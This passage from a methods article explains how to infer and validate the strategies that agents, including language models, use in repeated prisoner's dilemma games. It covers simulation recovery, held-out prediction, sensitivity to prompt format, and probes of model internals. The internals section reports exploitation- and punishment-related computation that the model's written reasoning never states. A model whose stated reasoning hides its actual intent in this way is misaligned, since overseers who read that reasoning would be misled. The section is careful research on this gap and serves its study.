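The simulated agents should resemble the real one, as an example from Wilson and Collins shows. They simulated 1,000 learners making 1,000 choices each, using a model with two parameters, a learning rate and a number that sets how consistently the learner picks the better option. Fitting the model recovered the learning rate well when consistency was moderate, but less well when it was very low or very high. Similarly, a recovery rate calculated with 5% trembles is weak evidence of how well the method works on an agent that departs from its nearest strategy in 20% of rounds.

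Wilson and Collins also warn that successful recovery is a best case, because a known model generated the data and real behaviour is probably more complicated. An observer should therefore also simulate some agents that are not in the candidate set. Tit-for-two-tats is a good test. After its own defection, it copies the partner's last move, exactly as TFT does. Without trembles, the method above would never prefer grim trigger or WSLS to TFT for this agent, however long the game. But against a coin-flipper, the agent cooperates after two-thirds of CD rounds, whereas TFT always defects after CD. The TFT label would look secure, and an observer could detect the error only from the mismatches after CD.

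### Predicting games left out of the fit

A more flexible model nearly always fits the data used to build it better than a simpler one does. Wilson and Collins describe the extreme case, a model with one parameter for every choice, which fits perfectly but can't predict new choices. An observer can guard against this by fitting the strategy on some games and testing how well it predicts the agent's moves in others. The observer should hold out whole games, because rounds from the same game share an opening and whatever style the agent settled into.

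The prediction should also be compared with simple baselines. The agent in the memory-one example cooperated after 90 of 100 visits to CC, 12 of 40 to CD, 30 of 40 to DC and 10 of 20 to DD. If the held-out games gave the same counts, predicting the more likely move in each state would be right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for always predicting cooperation and 61% for predicting that the agent repeats its last move.

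Predicting that the agent copies its partner would also be right 79% of the time, so by this measure the fitted vector adds nothing to TFT. The vector does better only when the observer scores the predicted probabilities instead of the best guesses. It makes the 200 responses about 13,000 times as probable as TFT with a 21% tremble rate does, because it assigns a low probability to defection after CC and roughly even odds to the two responses after DD, while TFT gives every departure from copying the same probability.

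For some language models, repeating the last move is a hard baseline to beat. If the four last-round states count equally, this baseline predicts (1 + persistence)/2 of moves correctly, and copying the partner's last move predicts (1 + reciprocity)/2. With Han and colleagues' contrasts, the two rules are right 84% and 59% of the time for Grok 4.20, and 64% and 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5. An inferred strategy that predicted 80% of Grok's moves would therefore do worse than the repeat-last-move baseline, which ignores the partner.

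Overall accuracy can also hide errors in the rounds that matter. When an AllC agent with 1% trembles plays itself, about 98% of rounds are CC. AllC would predict 99% of the agent's moves correctly and TFT 98%, although TFT would be wrong about nearly every response to a partner's defection. The observer should therefore report accuracy separately for each last-round state.

### Letting the fitted strategy play

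Each prediction uses the real history up to that round, so one wrong prediction doesn't affect the next. In actual play, a wrong move would affect later rounds because the partner reacts to it. To see whether small errors add up, the observer can have the fitted strategy play the same partners and compare whole games with the agent's.

Fitting a memory-one strategy to tit-for-two-tats' play against a coin-flipper gives the responses (1, 0.67, 1, 0). The table compares the real agent with this fitted strategy.

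| Comparison | Real agent | Fitted replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation against a partner that alternates C and D | 100% | 83% |
| Its payoff per round against that partner | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| The partner's payoff per round | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| Further defections after one forced defection, playing a copy of itself | 0 | 0.5 on average |

The last row comes from the replacement's one-in-three chance of retaliating. Each retaliation is another defection, which the other copy may answer in turn, so the expected total is 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + ..., or one half. The fitted vector therefore slightly understates how well two such agents could recover from an accidental defection.

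A fitted strategy can match the agent's average cooperation while playing quite different games. In the game that Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube show, their model cooperated with AllC for seven rounds and then defected for 23. Six of its seven responses to CC were cooperative and none of its 22 responses to DC were, so a fitted memory-one strategy would cooperate after CC with probability 6/7 and never after DC. The fitted strategy would cooperate for 6.9 rounds on average, close to the model's seven. But it would first defect in round 8 in only about 6% of games, and in round 2 in one game out of seven. The observer should therefore compare when cooperation ends and how often it resumes, as well as the averages.

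Some of the partners must also defect at times, or AllC could replace TFT unnoticed.

### Changing the partner or the prompt

A strategy that passes these tests may still apply only to the conditions in which the observer collected the games. The last check is to collect new play with a different partner or an equivalent description of the game, fit the strategy again, and see whether the estimated responses shift beyond their uncertainty intervals.

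Two papers by the same team show how much the description can matter for language models. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, presented the first results in May, and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* extended them in October. The models played ten-round games with the payoffs used here, 30 games per condition. The researchers changed one part of the prompt at a time:

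- They wrote a persona, a strategic player looking for exploitable patterns, as plain prose, as a bullet list or as a table.
- They described the game in standard terms, as a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting someone, or in terms of risk.
- They showed earlier rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics.

In self-play, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose persona and in 23.0% with the bullet list, a drop of 75.2 percentage points (95% interval 62.0 to 88.3). The next table gives the largest difference between any two versions, in percentage points. Differences marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

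| Model in self-play | Persona format | Game framing | Memory format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 (n.s.) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 (n.s.) | 13.8 (n.s.) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 (n.s.) |

The May paper concluded that the persona format had essentially no effect on DeepSeek, since prose and bullets differed by only about one point. The October results agree on prose and bullets, but the table format lowered DeepSeek's cooperation by 7.7 points compared with prose. A model's stability under one rewording is therefore weak evidence that it will be stable under others. Memory format seems to have little effect on three of the models, but 30 games are too few to say the same for Gemini.

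Some of the versions are not quite equivalent. The prose persona ends a longer sentence with "staying competitive", while the bullet list has a separate instruction to "stay strategic and competitive". The risk framing describes cooperation as safer and defection as riskier, which is backwards for these payoffs, since a cooperator can get 0 and a defector always gets at least 1. The researchers also recorded answers as defections if they were still unreadable after one retry, so a format that produced more unreadable answers would appear to reduce cooperation. A change of 75 points is still important, but some of it may come from content instead of layout.

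The audits measure cooperation rates, so they don't show which part of the strategy changed. GPT-5.2 might have moved from TFT to something close to AllD, or a change in its opening move could account for the whole drop, with all four responses unchanged. For example, two grim-trigger players that each opened with cooperation 45% of the time, and otherwise never erred, would also cooperate in 23% of rounds over ten rounds. Fitting the strategy separately for each format would distinguish these cases.

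Self-play can also fail to reveal a large change in strategy. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate in self-play differed by only 1.2 percentage points between the prose and table personas. Against TFT, AllC, AllD and a random player, the average absolute difference was 58.9 percentage points. In the May results, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more against AllC with the table than with prose. A player facing AllC earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so GPT-5.2 must have cooperated in practically every round with prose and defected in practically every round with the table.

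That result is hard to reconcile with self-play, where GPT-5.2 cooperated in 97% of rounds with the table persona. It must have opened with cooperation in at least 70% of those games, yet it opened with defection against AllC. The partners' moves can't explain the difference, because the model hadn't seen any when it chose its opening. Perhaps its behaviour changed between the two sets of runs, or the prompts differed in some way besides the persona. The October prompts call the other player "Opponent" in games against scripts and "Other agent" in self-play. The researchers compare the two settings to measure whether interaction amplifies the effect of a prompt change, and a difference in wording would confound that comparison. An observer who changes the partner should keep the prompt's wording the same.

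If the refitted strategy differs, the observer has two descriptions, each limited to its own conditions. Ye and colleagues distinguish changes that are relevant to the claim from changes of implementation. If the agent played differently when the temptation payoff was larger, that would limit where a claim about reciprocity holds, but if it played differently when the prompt used bullet points, the claim would partly describe the prompt. Ye and colleagues accept that nobody can test every variation and suggest matching the effort to the strength of the claim, so a statement about one model under one prompt needs much less testing than a statement about language models in general.

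### Comparing the description with internal evidence

An observer with access to the model's internals can check whether its computations fit the strategy inferred from its moves. The most relevant evidence comes from Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, who probed their model's next move and its guess about its partner after each sentence of its reasoning. They did this in 250 games, 50 against each of five partner types: TFT, grim trigger, AllC, AllD and a random player.

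Judged by behaviour alone, the model's strategy against TFT would look something like grim trigger. Its average probability of defection rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten, as mutual defections filled the ten-round history in the prompt. The internal readings suggest that the model instead guesses its partner's type and chooses its move based on that guess. It increasingly mistook TFT for AllD, but when its reasoning ended by correctly identifying TFT, it tended to cooperate.

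The observer can test which of these two descriptions is right by editing the history to make the partner's copying obvious. A grim-trigger player will keep defecting, while a player that has misread its partner should return to cooperation. Without such a test, the internal evidence only suggests an alternative description. The probe names the five types, which the game prompt never does, so it may lead the model to make a classification it would not otherwise make.

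The misreading isn't always a mistake in reasoning either, because after ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible history fits TFT, AllD and a triggered grim trigger equally well. But in 94.6% of the TFT rounds that ended with the wrong type, the model had picked the right one earlier in its reasoning and then dropped it. Across all TFT rounds, the probability of cooperating, which the researchers count as the best reply, was 0.71 before the model reasoned and 0.35 afterwards.

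Written reasoning is an incomplete guide to these computations. The researchers also used a "Jacobian lens", which estimates which words the activity in a model's middle layers makes the model more likely to write. In one round against TFT, the lens showed words related to "exploit" 605 tokens before the model wrote anything similar. In about 70% of the rounds where the lens showed words about punishment, the model never wrote them. These punishment words don't show that the model has detected a partner that retaliates, because they appeared most often against the random player, which can't retaliate. The researchers divided each round's reasoning into segments, and the words appeared in 74% of segments against the random player, compared with 70% against TFT.

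Removing a sentence from the reasoning changed the model's predictions for later sentences, which is evidence that the text matters to the computation. The evidence linking the partner guess to the move is still mainly correlational. Showing that the guess causes the move would require changing the model's internal representation of the partner and seeing whether the move changes. The researchers suggest a similar experiment as future work.

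### What a report should state

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* proposes an "audit card" that begins with the exact claim, lists the planned changes and what would count as preserving the claim, and ends by calling the result robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive. A report on an inferred strategy can follow the same plan. It should also give readers enough detail to see which other strategies remain possible:

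- what access the observer had (logs, live play, queries or internals), with the model version, prompt, sampling settings and amount of history shown
- which partners the agent faced, whether they reacted to its moves, and how many games and rounds it played with each
- the number of visits to each last-round state, counted separately for each partner, including the states with none
- the candidate set, how often the method recovered each member in simulation, and what it returned for simulated agents outside the set
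- the tremble rate, whether the observer estimated or assumed it, and how unreadable answers were coded
- the rival strategies that the data do not exclude, with a history that would separate them (for TFT and grim trigger, a partner that defects once and then cooperates)
- whether anyone randomised the partner's moves, forced a deviation or edited a history, and how many times. If nobody did, the report should describe the conditional cooperation rates as associations.
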